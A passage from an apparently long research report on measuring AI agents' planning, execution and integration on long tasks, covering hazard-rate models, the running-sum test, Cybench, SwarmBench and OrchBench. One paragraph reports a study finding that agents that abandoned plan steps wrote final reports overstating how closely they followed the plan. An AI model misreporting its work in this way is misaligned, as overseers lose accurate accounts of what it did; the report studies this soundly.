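where t is again the task's length and h the 50% horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought a constant hazard would arise if a long task were a series of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole thing.

This is the D × E × I model with perfect planning, perfect integration and no retries. E depends only on the project's total length, so it doesn't matter how finely the planner splits the work. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a 2^−40 chance, or about one in a trillion, of building the booking system alone. Under METR's logistic curve, the chance was 4%.

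Ord later abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting a re-analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant hazard and anything lower means a declining one; for AI agents it came out at about 0.6. The Weibull curve gives the same agent about a 0.2% chance of success on the booking system. All three curves fit METR's data reasonably well for tasks near the agent's horizon, so the data can't show which of these very different predictions is right.

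By these formulas, an agent that succeeds on 95% of ten-hour subtasks, as the executors here do, would need a 50% horizon of about 135 hours if its hazard were constant, or about 300 hours on the logistic curve used earlier. Recent models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

The hazard may not decline at all. Zhao points out that a set of tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from one task to another produces the same pattern, because the longest tasks an agent completes are mostly ones that are easy for their length. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's original data, Zhao's estimates for all five frontier models pointed towards a hazard that rises during a task. In the newer data, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and it disappeared for tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao's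 method also rests on assumptions that these data can't test.

Controlled experiments give some support to a rising hazard, meaning that an agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or old models on artificial tasks with a known number of steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, constant per-step reliability best described how success fell with length. Yet within long runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of the steps to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

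A rising failure rate would not show whether planning or execution is to blame, because execution errors could compound or longer tasks could need more planning per hour. Sinha and colleagues' version of the constant-rate formula does show how much execution matters. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% horizon of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. With those four extra percentage points, the agent can complete a project about five times as long at the same odds, provided the plan is sound.

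### Proposed causes of failure on long tasks

Researchers have suggested many reasons why agents do worse on longer tasks. The four tests can separate some of them:

| Proposed cause | Factor | What an evaluator would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Small random slips add up | E | The plan-supplied score falls with length, and retries restore most of it |
| Earlier mistakes in the agent's record lead to more mistakes | E | Using a fresh executor for each subtask helps |
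| The agent lacks specialist knowledge | E, sometimes D | Retries fail in the same way each time |
| Longer tasks are vaguer and need judgement or taste | D | The executor-supplied score is low on loosely defined projects |
| The agent manages time and computing resources badly, or persists with a failing approach | D | The executor-supplied score drops when there is a budget or something goes wrong |
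| The agent loses track of work it has already done | I, sometimes D | The both-supplied score falls as the number of pieces grows |

The best evidence that poor execution causes failures on long tasks is that models make more errors as a task goes on, even when given the plan. Sinha and colleagues found that some of this increase comes from models seeing their own earlier mistakes, though models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. They argue that people have misread such failures as an inability to plan. On the puzzles behind one well-known claim that models can't plan, the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong.

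Starting afresh for each subtask should keep one executor's mistakes from affecting the next, but it can also remove information the next one needs. Mittal found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when the agent kept only a short summary and its most recent steps. A fresh executor depends on the planner to pass on what it needs from earlier work, so a failure that looks like poor execution may really be poor delegation.

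Some causes of failure involve both planning and execution. For example, Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle in messy environments, where the agent often has to go looking for information. A planner has to find out that the payment provider is about to withdraw an interface before assigning the subtasks that use it, and an executor has to notice that the interface no longer works. A supplied plan that already contains this information removes both problems, so the evaluator should record what the plan's author had to discover while writing it.

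## Testing execution with the plan supplied

In a plan-supplied test, the evaluator gives the model a written plan with the steps, their order and any knowledge they require. The evaluator then repeats the test with longer and longer tasks of the same kind until the model's success rate drops below a chosen level.

Evaluators can't easily change the length of a task without also changing how hard its steps are. An evaluator could give the model the plan for 5 of the booking system's subtasks, then 10, 20 and all 40. But if the payment link comes late and is harder than the calendar, the longer runs will include harder steps, and the score will fall even if the model's reliability stays the same. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because every step can be equally hard.

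### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built a very simple test of this kind. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "chair" is 40 and "bread" is −15, the total after a first turn with both words should be 25.

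The list of words is the plan, since it fixes what to look up and when, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so only looking up and adding are left. The researchers can make the task longer by adding turns or putting more words in each turn.

The test has two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step, and the model's horizon is the first step at which this share falls below half. Turn accuracy measures whether the model added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy therefore separates new mistakes from inherited ones, which a pass-or-fail score can't do.

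The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Over long runs, the models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of numbers. They struggled to keep the total up to date, especially while also looking things up.

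Turn accuracy also fell as the conversations went on. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, models did worse regardless of size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because after a series of wrong answers the most likely next answer is another wrong one.

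In the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking models to recheck their last total helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking soon filled their context windows. Showing models only the most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

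Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in a single turn. Without it, no model managed more than six, not even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers then searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table below converts each length into an error rate, assuming the rate is the same at every step.

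| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

At a constant error rate, the 50% lengths would be about three times longer. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the table is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current ability.

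### What the running sum leaves out

A person taking ten seconds per step would need about six hours to do GPT-5's 2,176 additions, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 could do any six hours of engineering. Every step of the running sum is the same, the task doesn't change along the way, and there is nothing to discover. An agent with a programming tool could write a few lines of code and get the total right every time.

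The scoring is also stricter than real work, because a single slip fails the whole run, while a programmer who notices a mistake can usually undo it. But the running sum has only one correct route. In a real project, an agent could depart from the supplied plan and still succeed, and the evaluator would have to decide whether that counts.

Sinha and colleagues accept most of this, and describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They judged this by hand, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, so the percentages are rough.

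A poor score on an execution test is more informative than a good one. A model that loses track of a running total after 15 turns will probably struggle with 40 dependent subtasks, but one that keeps track for 2,000 steps may still fail at the first unclear instruction.

### Whether agents follow the plan

In a more realistic test, the agent may ignore the supplied plan, and its score then reflects its own planning as well as its execution.

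Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens with plans that the models wrote themselves. Each model first chose one of four planning modes:

- Predefined: write the whole plan at the start and never change it.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps.
- Hierarchical: split the task into subgoals and hand them to workers.
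- Search: write several plans, carry out each one and let a judge pick the best attempt.

In one condition, the researchers put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent, which reasons, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In another, a router, which is a fixed rule with no AI in it, sent the task to a control program built to make the agent work in the chosen mode.

When the plan was only in the prompt, most runs departed from it. According to the paper's abstract, 22 to 45% of runs kept the declared structure on three of the four benchmarks, but the detailed results go as low as 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On the fourth benchmark, a set of web-browsing tasks called WebArena, the detailed results range from 42 to 68%. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps,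 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These percentages depend on a strict rule that counts an agent as following the plan only if it carries out every checkable step in the declared order. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The gap looks real, but its exact size depends on what counts as following a plan.

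Enforcing the plan raised success rates. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 44% of tasks with no plan, 48% with the plan in the prompt and 72% with the router. It reached 92% when the researchers ignored its choice of mode and used search for every task. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved 38% of bugs with no plan, 36% with one in the prompt, about 42% with the router and 44% when the researchers used the hierarchical mode for every bug. The models' choices of mode were no better than random draws with the same overall preferences.

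Some of the 92% comes from extra attempts, since search runs several plans for each task. Oota and colleagues compared search with three independent runs by an ordinary agent, using the same judge to pick the best run. Search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

Departing from a plan isn't always a failure, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps, and that this made no difference to whether a human later had to intervene. It also found that when agents had left the plan, their final reports made the work sound closer to the plan than it was. An evaluator should therefore judge adherence from the log of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

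How the plan is given to the model can affect how well the model carries it out. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plan to Action* that repeating the plan every five steps improved bug-fixing for all four models they tested. Giving the model subtasks one at a time probably has the same effect, and it is closer to how a planner would delegate them.

### Scoring a long task by its subtasks

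Cybench is a set of 40 security exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the exercises from four competitions and measured their difficulty by how long the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

The researchers also broke the tasks into subtasks, each a question with a checkable answer. The equivalent for a software bug would be to ask which file causes the fault, then which line, then for a working fix. The questions show the agent the route without doing the work. They produce three scores:

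- Unguided: whether the agent completes the task with no subtasks.
- Subtask-guided: whether it gets the final answer after working through the subtasks in order.
- Subtask performance: the share of all the subtasks it answers correctly.

The last question always asks for the same thing as the whole task, so the unguided and subtask-guided scores measure success at the same goal. These were the results for five of the eight models in 2024, with one attempt each:

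| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

Guidance raised the scores of four of the eight models, lowered three and left one unchanged, and the average score rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%. It should have helped much more if the models had failed mainly because they couldn't find the right approach, so execution seems to have been the main limit. On the hardest task, no model succeeded even when the subtasks pointed to the right method.

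The comparison is weak, however. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop is a single task. Agents also had 15 rounds of action for an unguided task but up to 5 for each subtask, so an agent with five subtasks could act 25 times. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a more capable command line, guidance raised its score from 20% to 27.5%. The hardest task it solved with guidance had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest it solved without. Guidance may start to matter once a model can carry out most of the steps.

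None of these scores describes current models. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks it attempted in each of ten trials, according to *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic calling the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". LLM Stats' *CyBench* also lists the model at 100% and describes its figures as unguided success rates. Guidance can't improve a perfect score, so the comparison is no longer informative for this model. It could still be useful for weaker models, such as Grok-4.1 Thinking, which LLM Stats lists at 39%.

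Comparing published figures requires checking which score each one uses. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*, o1-preview's 2024 result was 47% when measured by the share of subtasks solved, while its unguided result was 10%.

Newer security tests use longer tasks and count milestones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs simulated networks in which an agent must complete many steps in sequence. According to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of one simulation in at least one of ten attempts. On a seven-step simulation, the leading model listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.1 steps with a limit of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 1.4 steps with 100 million.

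Milestones show where an agent stops, but they don't show whether planning or execution stopped it, because the agent still has to plan its own route. An evaluator could find out by restarting the agent from the last milestone it reached and telling it the next one. If the agent then reaches it, the earlier failure was probably in planning.

Models also quickly outgrow fixed sets of tasks. Tests meant to last for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The running sum has an advantage because the evaluator can always make it longer.

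### How a supplied plan can mislead

A plan that suits a person may not suit the model. Liu and colleagues tested this in 21,120 bug-fixing runs, using four models and eight versions of a plan. The standard plan is the usual human routine: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Removing it lowered every model's success rate, but leaving out just one phase could do more harm than removing the whole plan. Telling agents to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and end made little difference to the two models that already did so unprompted, and hurt the performance of DeepSeek-V3, which didn't.

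Each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. Much of this was chance. When the researchers limited the comparison to bugs with consistent results, 4 to 16 per model remained. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan told the model to reproduce the bug first, and the model wrote a faulty test and spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers caution that the models may have remembered some of these fixes from training.

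Small differences in a plan can have large, unexpected effects. When the plan asked for a summary of the changes at the end, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands on 413 of the 497 bugs. Testing only that version of the plan would have made the model look almost incapable of execution. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, but the result is a good reason to try more than one version of any plan.

A plan that is too detailed has the opposite effect, because it includes part of the execution. For the clinics' reminder messages, a plan could specify only which data to read and which check the finished piece must pass. Or it could name every function, list the database columns and explain how to convert the times. The more detailed plan would leave the executor few decisions to make, and a ten-hour subtask might become a two-hour one. An assessor who compared the high plan-supplied score with a low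 end-to-end score would then attribute the gap to poor planning, even though the model couldn't have executed the work without the extra detail.

Three precautions would limit both errors. First, the evaluator can have skilled people carry out the plan to check that it works, and record how long they take. The evaluator can then use that time as the task's length, instead of the length of the original project. Second, the evaluator can write the plan at two levels of detail and see how much the score changes. Third, if the model has already completed a smaller project of the same kind, the evaluator can compare its score using a plan drawn from that run with its score using the human plan. If the model does much better with its own plan, the human plan probably lowered its score.

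## Testing planning with reliable executors supplied

When the evaluator supplies the executors, the planner receives the goal, writes instructions for the subtasks, reads the executors' results and assigns more work until it declares the project finished. The evaluator then tests the product.

Researchers already used this approach in 2024, when they had people carry out by hand the clicks that a web-browsing model described in words. Projects are much longer now, and an evaluator has more to decide before the first run.

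### Choosing the project and its hidden test

The project should be many times longer than the largest subtask an executor will accept, or there will be little to plan. It should be harmless but similar to the project the assessor is worried about, and it shouldn't have a well-known plan that the model could remember from training. At least one thing should change midway so that the planner has to revise its plan. In the clinics' booking system, the payment provider could withdraw its interface once the planner has ordered a third of the work.

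The outcome test, which the planner never sees, checks what the finished product does. A simulated patient could book from another time zone, pay, move the appointment and check that a reminder arrives at the right hour. The test shouldn't check internal details such as the names of database tables, or only plans that resemble the evaluator's would pass. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a safeguard against this, in which one role writes the tests and another writes a reference solution. Both work from the same approved task description, and neither can see the other's code or results.

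### Capping the size of subtasks

To keep the executors from doing the planner's job, a cap limits the length of the subtasks they will accept, measured in the time a skilled human would need. With a cap of ten hours, the 400-hour booking system must be split into at least 40 subtasks.

To judge whether each instruction fits under the cap, a person or a separate model can read only the instruction and its attached files and estimate how long a skilled newcomer would need. Timing an AI executor wouldn't work, because AI executors are much faster than people at the tasks they can do. If the estimate is over the cap, the instruction goes back to the planner without advice on how to split it. These estimates will be rough, so the evaluator should first test the estimator on tasks with measured human completion times.

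A planner could get around the cap by ordering "continue the work" 40 times, which would leave the executors to plan the project one after another. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring every instruction to specify a finished result and a way to check it.

### The executor's contract

The evaluator should write down in advance what the executors will and won't do, and keep it the same for every planner. A workable contract might say that an executor:

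- accepts one written instruction at a time, with the files it refers to and the check that the result must pass
- returns the result, the outcome of the check and a short factual report, or the reason it couldn't finish
- asks a question only if a necessary fact is missing or the instruction has two readings, and never suggests an answer
- changes nothing outside its instruction, even if it notices a mistake there
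- remembers nothing from earlier subtasks.

The rule about questions is the hardest to get right. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, gives the executor only a brief summary of the task and tells it to ask the planner if the requirements are unclear. This is realistic, but a good question can alert the planner to a problem it hadn't foreseen, as when the executor building the reminders asks whether appointment times are local or universal. An evaluator can count the questions and rerun some projects with questions forbidden, so that the executor has to follow the most literal reading of the plan. If the score drops sharply, the executors had been finding gaps in the plan.

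The executors also have to stay the same for every planner tested. When training a planner in *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) updated only the planner and treated the frozen executors as part of the environment. An evaluator should likewise fix the executors' model versions, prompts and tools.

### Keeping the planner from doing the work

A planner that can write code may build the hard parts itself, which turns the test back into an end-to-end test. In *ODSA* (2026), a system in which one model directs fresh copies of itself, the planner never attempts the problem, so the final answer always comes from a worker. This rule isn't enough for a planning test because each worker sees the whole problem and returns a complete candidate solution. The planner can therefore succeed by requesting and comparing attempts, without dividing the problem into parts.

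TeamBench uses a rule better suited to long projects. Its planner has the full specification but can't run commands or change files, and its executor doesn't have the full specification.

Stricter rules can also distort the result, because a planner that can't look at anything may fail for that reason alone. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared delegation with direct work on questions from before and after the planning model's knowledge cutoff. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the planner lacked the relevant knowledge, delegating could make accuracy much worse, while the same model did much better using the tools itself.

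For most projects, a reasonable compromise is to let the planner read the requirements, the logs and the pieces the executors return, and run the unfinished product, but not write any part of it. The planner must then notice when two pieces don't fit together and assign the work of joining them as another subtask.

### Setting budgets

The evaluator should limit the total executor hours, the attempts per subtask, the number of questions and the amount of text the planner can write. Otherwise, the planner could order many versions of each subtask and keep whichever works. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of delegation in office and research work, limited each planner and executor to 100 steps, two hours and a context window of 128,000 tokens.

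A limit on executor time is easier to interpret if it is based on how much a person used on the same project. Suppose a human planner needs 480 executor-hours to finish the booking system, including repairs. A limit of 720 hours leaves room for mistakes but not for doing the whole project twice. With a much tighter limit, the test would mostly measure how sparingly the AI uses executors.

### Reference planners

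A score of 45% could be good or bad, depending on the project. The evaluator therefore needs two other planners to run the same projects with the same executors, contract and budgets.

One baseline is a human expert who has managed similar projects. If the expert usually fails, the project is too hard or the executors aren't reliable, and the model's failures are weak evidence about its planning. The expert should get a new project each time, because people plan a project better the second time.

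The other is a naive splitter, a fixed rule that involves no judgement. It might turn each paragraph of the requirements into a subtask, send out all the subtasks at once and combine the results. If the naive splitter does almost as well as the expert, the project doesn't need much planning.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) uses similar reference points for agents that edit the same code. It compares agents with no coordination, agents warned when their edits collide, and agents with an advance plan that divides up the code and sets the merge order. Its measurements come from a real merge of the agents' work. The warning system would be a useful third reference planner for projects where integration is hard, because it shows how well agents can do by only reacting to problems.

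### Four ways to make executors

Human experts come closest to an ideal executor, which would complete any well-specified subtask, but they are very expensive. Ten runs of the booking system would take at least 4,000 hours of their work, more than Kwa and colleagues collected to measure how long METR's original tasks take people. People can also hide planning errors by making sense of poor instructions. An engineer who has built payment systems may add refunds even if the planner forgot them. Anyone who builds the calendar in one run will know what it needs in the next, so each run requires new people or a new project.

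**A stronger model with checks and retries** is far cheaper, but it is hard to make reliable enough. For all 40 subtasks to succeed in 95% of runs, each must succeed about 99.9% of the time. On the logistic curve used earlier, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 77% of ten-hour subtasks in one attempt. With a perfect checker and up to five independent attempts per subtask, all 40 would succeed about 97% of the time, but METR's data suggest that attempts often aren't independent.

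The evaluator also cannot write the checks in advance, because the planner invents the subtasks. A separate model has to write them from the instructions, and it will make mistakes. The safest approach is probably to lower the cap to about an hour, where the same executor would succeed on about 95% of first attempts, and have a person finish the subtasks that still fail.

If the model being tested is the strongest available, copies of it can serve as executors on subtasks far shorter than its own horizon. But a copy may correctly interpret an ambiguous instruction that anyone else would misread, so the test may overstate how well the model writes instructions.

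**Simulated executors** are programs that simulate carrying out the steps of a plan. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them to test planners for household robots in a simulated smart home. A request such as washing a shirt takes about ten subtasks, including going to the washing machine, loading the shirt and closing the door. The researchers replaced the robot's learned control system with scripted routines that completed every physical subtask. They scored the share of the correct plan that the robot completed before it first missed a subtask.

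The scripted routines scored 100% when given the correct plan, so any lower score came from planning errors. The five planners, mostly small models, scored between 9.8% and 57.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did best.

Pyo and colleagues also supplied correct plans to two learned control systems, so their data can be used to test the D × E × I model. The planner Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.1% with scripted executors, and the control systems scored 24.2% and 17.2% with correct plans and software access to the appliances. Multiplying the planner's score by each control system's score predicts about 8% and 6% when the planner directs them. The measured scores were both around 10%, so the first prediction was fairly close and the second was more than 40% too low. The scores measure partial progress on only 40 tasks, so even a correct model might not fit them closely.

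Scripted executors take little effort to run once built, but they can only do what the evaluator foresaw. It is obvious how to script "go to the dishwasher" but not "design the refund process". Scripts also don't misread a badly written instruction as a person would.

**A fixed pool of ordinary models** is the easiest option. Every planner chooses from the same executors, so comparisons between planners are fair, but the executors fail often. The score also depends on how well the planner knows each model's strengths. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the planner splits the task and a separate matcher chooses the workers. An evaluator could do the same to measure decomposition and instructions alone.

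| Executors | Main cost | Main distortion | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Hundreds of hours per run | Repair bad plans and learn between runs | A few runs to confirm cheaper results |
| Stronger model with checks and retries | Computing, and people for the failed subtasks | Reliable only on short subtasks | Most runs |
| Simulated executors | Building the simulator | Handle only foreseen work, and forgive vague instructions | Screening many planners or project sizes |
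| Fixed pool of ordinary models | Computing | Make the planner look worse when they fail | Ranking planners |

Evaluators should first test the executors with a good human-written plan. If the executors can't complete the project from that plan, they aren't reliable enough for testing the AI's planning.

### SwarmBench

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, built the fullest test so far of models as planners with a fixed pool. It has eight tasks with 50 samples each, or 400 in all. Three tasks mainly test decomposition: hard mathematics problems, questions about more than 24 documents at once, and downloading about 11 specified files from a simulated website full of drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. Another three mainly test delegation:

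- Paper review: the planner creates reviewers with different concerns, such as novelty or completeness.
- Root-cause analysis: the planner has to find out why a software system failed, using logs, metrics and traces.
- Treasure hunt: the planner directs fast scouts and slow carriers on a hidden map, and scores only for chests that reach the base.

The last two, writing a long survey article and filling in a table from web searches, mainly test integration.

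The planner can't use tools or answer a task itself, and the researchers hide part of the task's context from it. It creates executors as it goes, gives each one a role, and chooses a model for it from a pool of six, guided by short descriptions of what each model is good at. The pool consists of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gao and colleagues also ran each pool model alone on every task. These are the scores out of 100 for three of the ten planners, next to the best score by any pool model working alone:

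| Task | GPT-5.4 plans | Claude Sonnet 4.6 plans | Claude Haiku 4.5 plans | Best pool model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.0 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| File downloads | 87.8 | 61.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Many documents | 48.8 | 46.9 | 40.4 | 20.1 |
| Paper review | 77.2 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Root-cause analysis | 10.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Treasure hunt | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Survey article | 48.2 | 58.7 | 40.5 | 33.4 |
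| Web search table | 38.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Average | 50.5 | 43.5 | 33.1 | 24.4 |

The other seven planners averaged between 25.2 and 40.6. Every planner used the same pool, so the differences come from the planners. They are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points when Gao and colleagues repeated ten combinations of planner and task five times each.

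Claude Haiku 4.5 is both a planner and a member of the pool, so its results show what planning adds for one model. It averaged 33.1 as a planner and 23.8 alone. Some of that gain could come from using more compute, so Gao and colleagues gave Haiku alone the same budget on four of the tasks. On the survey article, the larger budget raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, still below the 40.5 it reached as a planner. Haiku also scored higher as a planner on the document questions and the web search, but not on root-cause analysis. On the file downloads, it did worse as a planner than alone, scoring 34.3 against 40.1.

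SwarmBench's executors are fixed but not reliable, which makes some of the low scores ambiguous. On root-cause analysis and the treasure hunt, no pool model scored above 3.2 alone, and no planner scored above 10.4. The planners may have directed the search badly, or the executors may have been unable to read the logs or move around the map even with good instructions. No human expert planned with the same pool, so the results don't show how well a good planner could have done with it.

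Another experiment suggests that the pool was only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes, summarised from earlier runs on the benchmark, on workflows, small tricks and the strengths of each pool model. Its root-cause score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 with the same executors. Across the four tasks they tried, leaving out the notes on the pool models lowered scores the most, by 2.5 points on average. SwarmBench therefore partly measures how well a planner knows its particular executors. Gao and colleagues also had another model grade the planners' conduct, and integration generally scored lowest.

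### OrchBench

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, removed the executors entirely. The planner receives a graph of subtasks with their dependencies, a limit on how much information each agent can hold, and a maximum number of agents. It decides which agent does each subtask, which results to pass between agents and how much to compress them. A simulator then calculates what would happen:

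1. It gives the plan a score of zero if the plan misses subtasks, uses too many agents or contains invalid assignments.
2. It goes through the subtasks in order of their dependencies, starting each one when its inputs are ready and its agent is free.
3. It looks for each input. An agent can reuse its own earlier results at no cost. A result from another agent arrives with whatever detail the plan kept. If the plan forgot to pass the result on, the simulator halves its quality.
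4. If an agent holds more than its limit, the simulator compresses what it holds, which costs tokens and loses quality, especially for results marked as fragile.
5. It sets the quality of the subtask's result to the geometric mean of its inputs' quality, less any loss from compression.

If the reminders in the booking system need results from both the database and the calendar, but the planner passes on only the database results, the inputs have qualities of 1 and 0.5. The reminders' quality is then √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71, which also lowers the quality of everything that depends on them. The simulated executor makes no mistakes of its own. The final score is the average of quality, speed and token efficiency.

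The researchers tested planners on graphs of 10 to 100 subtasks, built from real questions in finance, data science, paper reading and databases. Scores fell as the graphs grew, even for planners that passed on nearly every result. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed an average of only 0.07 handoffs per graph at both 20 and 100 subtasks, but its score fell from 0.743 to 0.573. Weaker planners missed more, with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini missing 22.7 per graph at 100 subtasks. At 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 missed about 872, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none. The planner writes a short set of rules that a program expands into a full plan, so one bad rule could cause hundreds of missed handoffs.

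Raising the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number that planners used but left the scores almost unchanged. Splitting work between agents also helped very little once a single agent could fit all of it in its context. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, teams scored 0.30 higher on quality than one agent working alone, but with 128,000 tokens the difference was 0.007. A planning test on a project that fits comfortably in one context window may therefore measure very little.

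To see how well the simulation predicts real runs, Ren and colleagues had six models direct real agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on an existing benchmark. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of the real results, and simulating took 1.3% of the tokens and 10.3% of the time. But with only six models the correlation is fragile, and leaving out one model changed it to between 0.42 and 0.95. Simulated speed and token economy make up two-thirds of the final score, but they predicted real time and token use poorly, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.61. The researchers say time and token use depend too much on the software running the agents.

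An experiment on real runs gives better evidence. For each of 20 tasks, the simulator picked one extra handoff to add to a real workflow if it predicted that one would help, and the average real score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. A model from the same developer as the executors graded the results, which weakens the evidence a little, but missing handoffs do seem to harm real projects.

OrchBench tests a narrow part of planning. The split into subtasks is a fixed input, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a planner breaks down a task. Handoffs also account for nearly all the difference between strong and weak planners. When the researchers replayed the same 100-subtask plans without the penalty for missed handoffs, Gemini's quality lead over Doubao shrank from 0.247 to 0.011. The graphs also have faults. Of the 70 that the researchers sampled, 24 were each rejected by at least one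 AI judge, often for repeated or artificial subtasks. Ren and colleagues recommend the simulation for initial screening, followed by real runs, and the evidence doesn't support using it for more than that.

### How the test goes wrong

A strong executor may repair a bad plan, which makes the planner look better than it is. These repairs sometimes appear in the executors' reports as work that nobody ordered. A more reliable check is to take a plan that succeeded, plant an error by changing the time format in one instruction or removing a dependency, and run the project again. If the reminders still arrive on time, the executors are fixing the plan. Telling them less about the project's goal or lowering the cap should reduce these repairs.

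The planner may instead put the solution in its instructions, such as finished code for an executor to copy. The project then succeeds because the planner can execute. Signs of this are instructions nearly as long as the results, long passages that appear in both, and scores that stay the same when the evaluator swaps in a much weaker executor.

SwarmBench's mathematics task may have this problem. Qwen3-30B had the lowest average of the ten planners but scored 69 on mathematics, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. No pool model scored above 32 alone. Gao and colleagues rated the planner as seeing more of the task in mathematics than in any of the others. The planner could have worked out much of the answer and passed it on in its instructions, though nobody has checked them.

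Limiting the length of instructions and banning finished code from them reduces how much of the executor's work the planner can do in its instructions. The length limit can't be too strict, because a good instruction often needs an exact data format, an example and a check.

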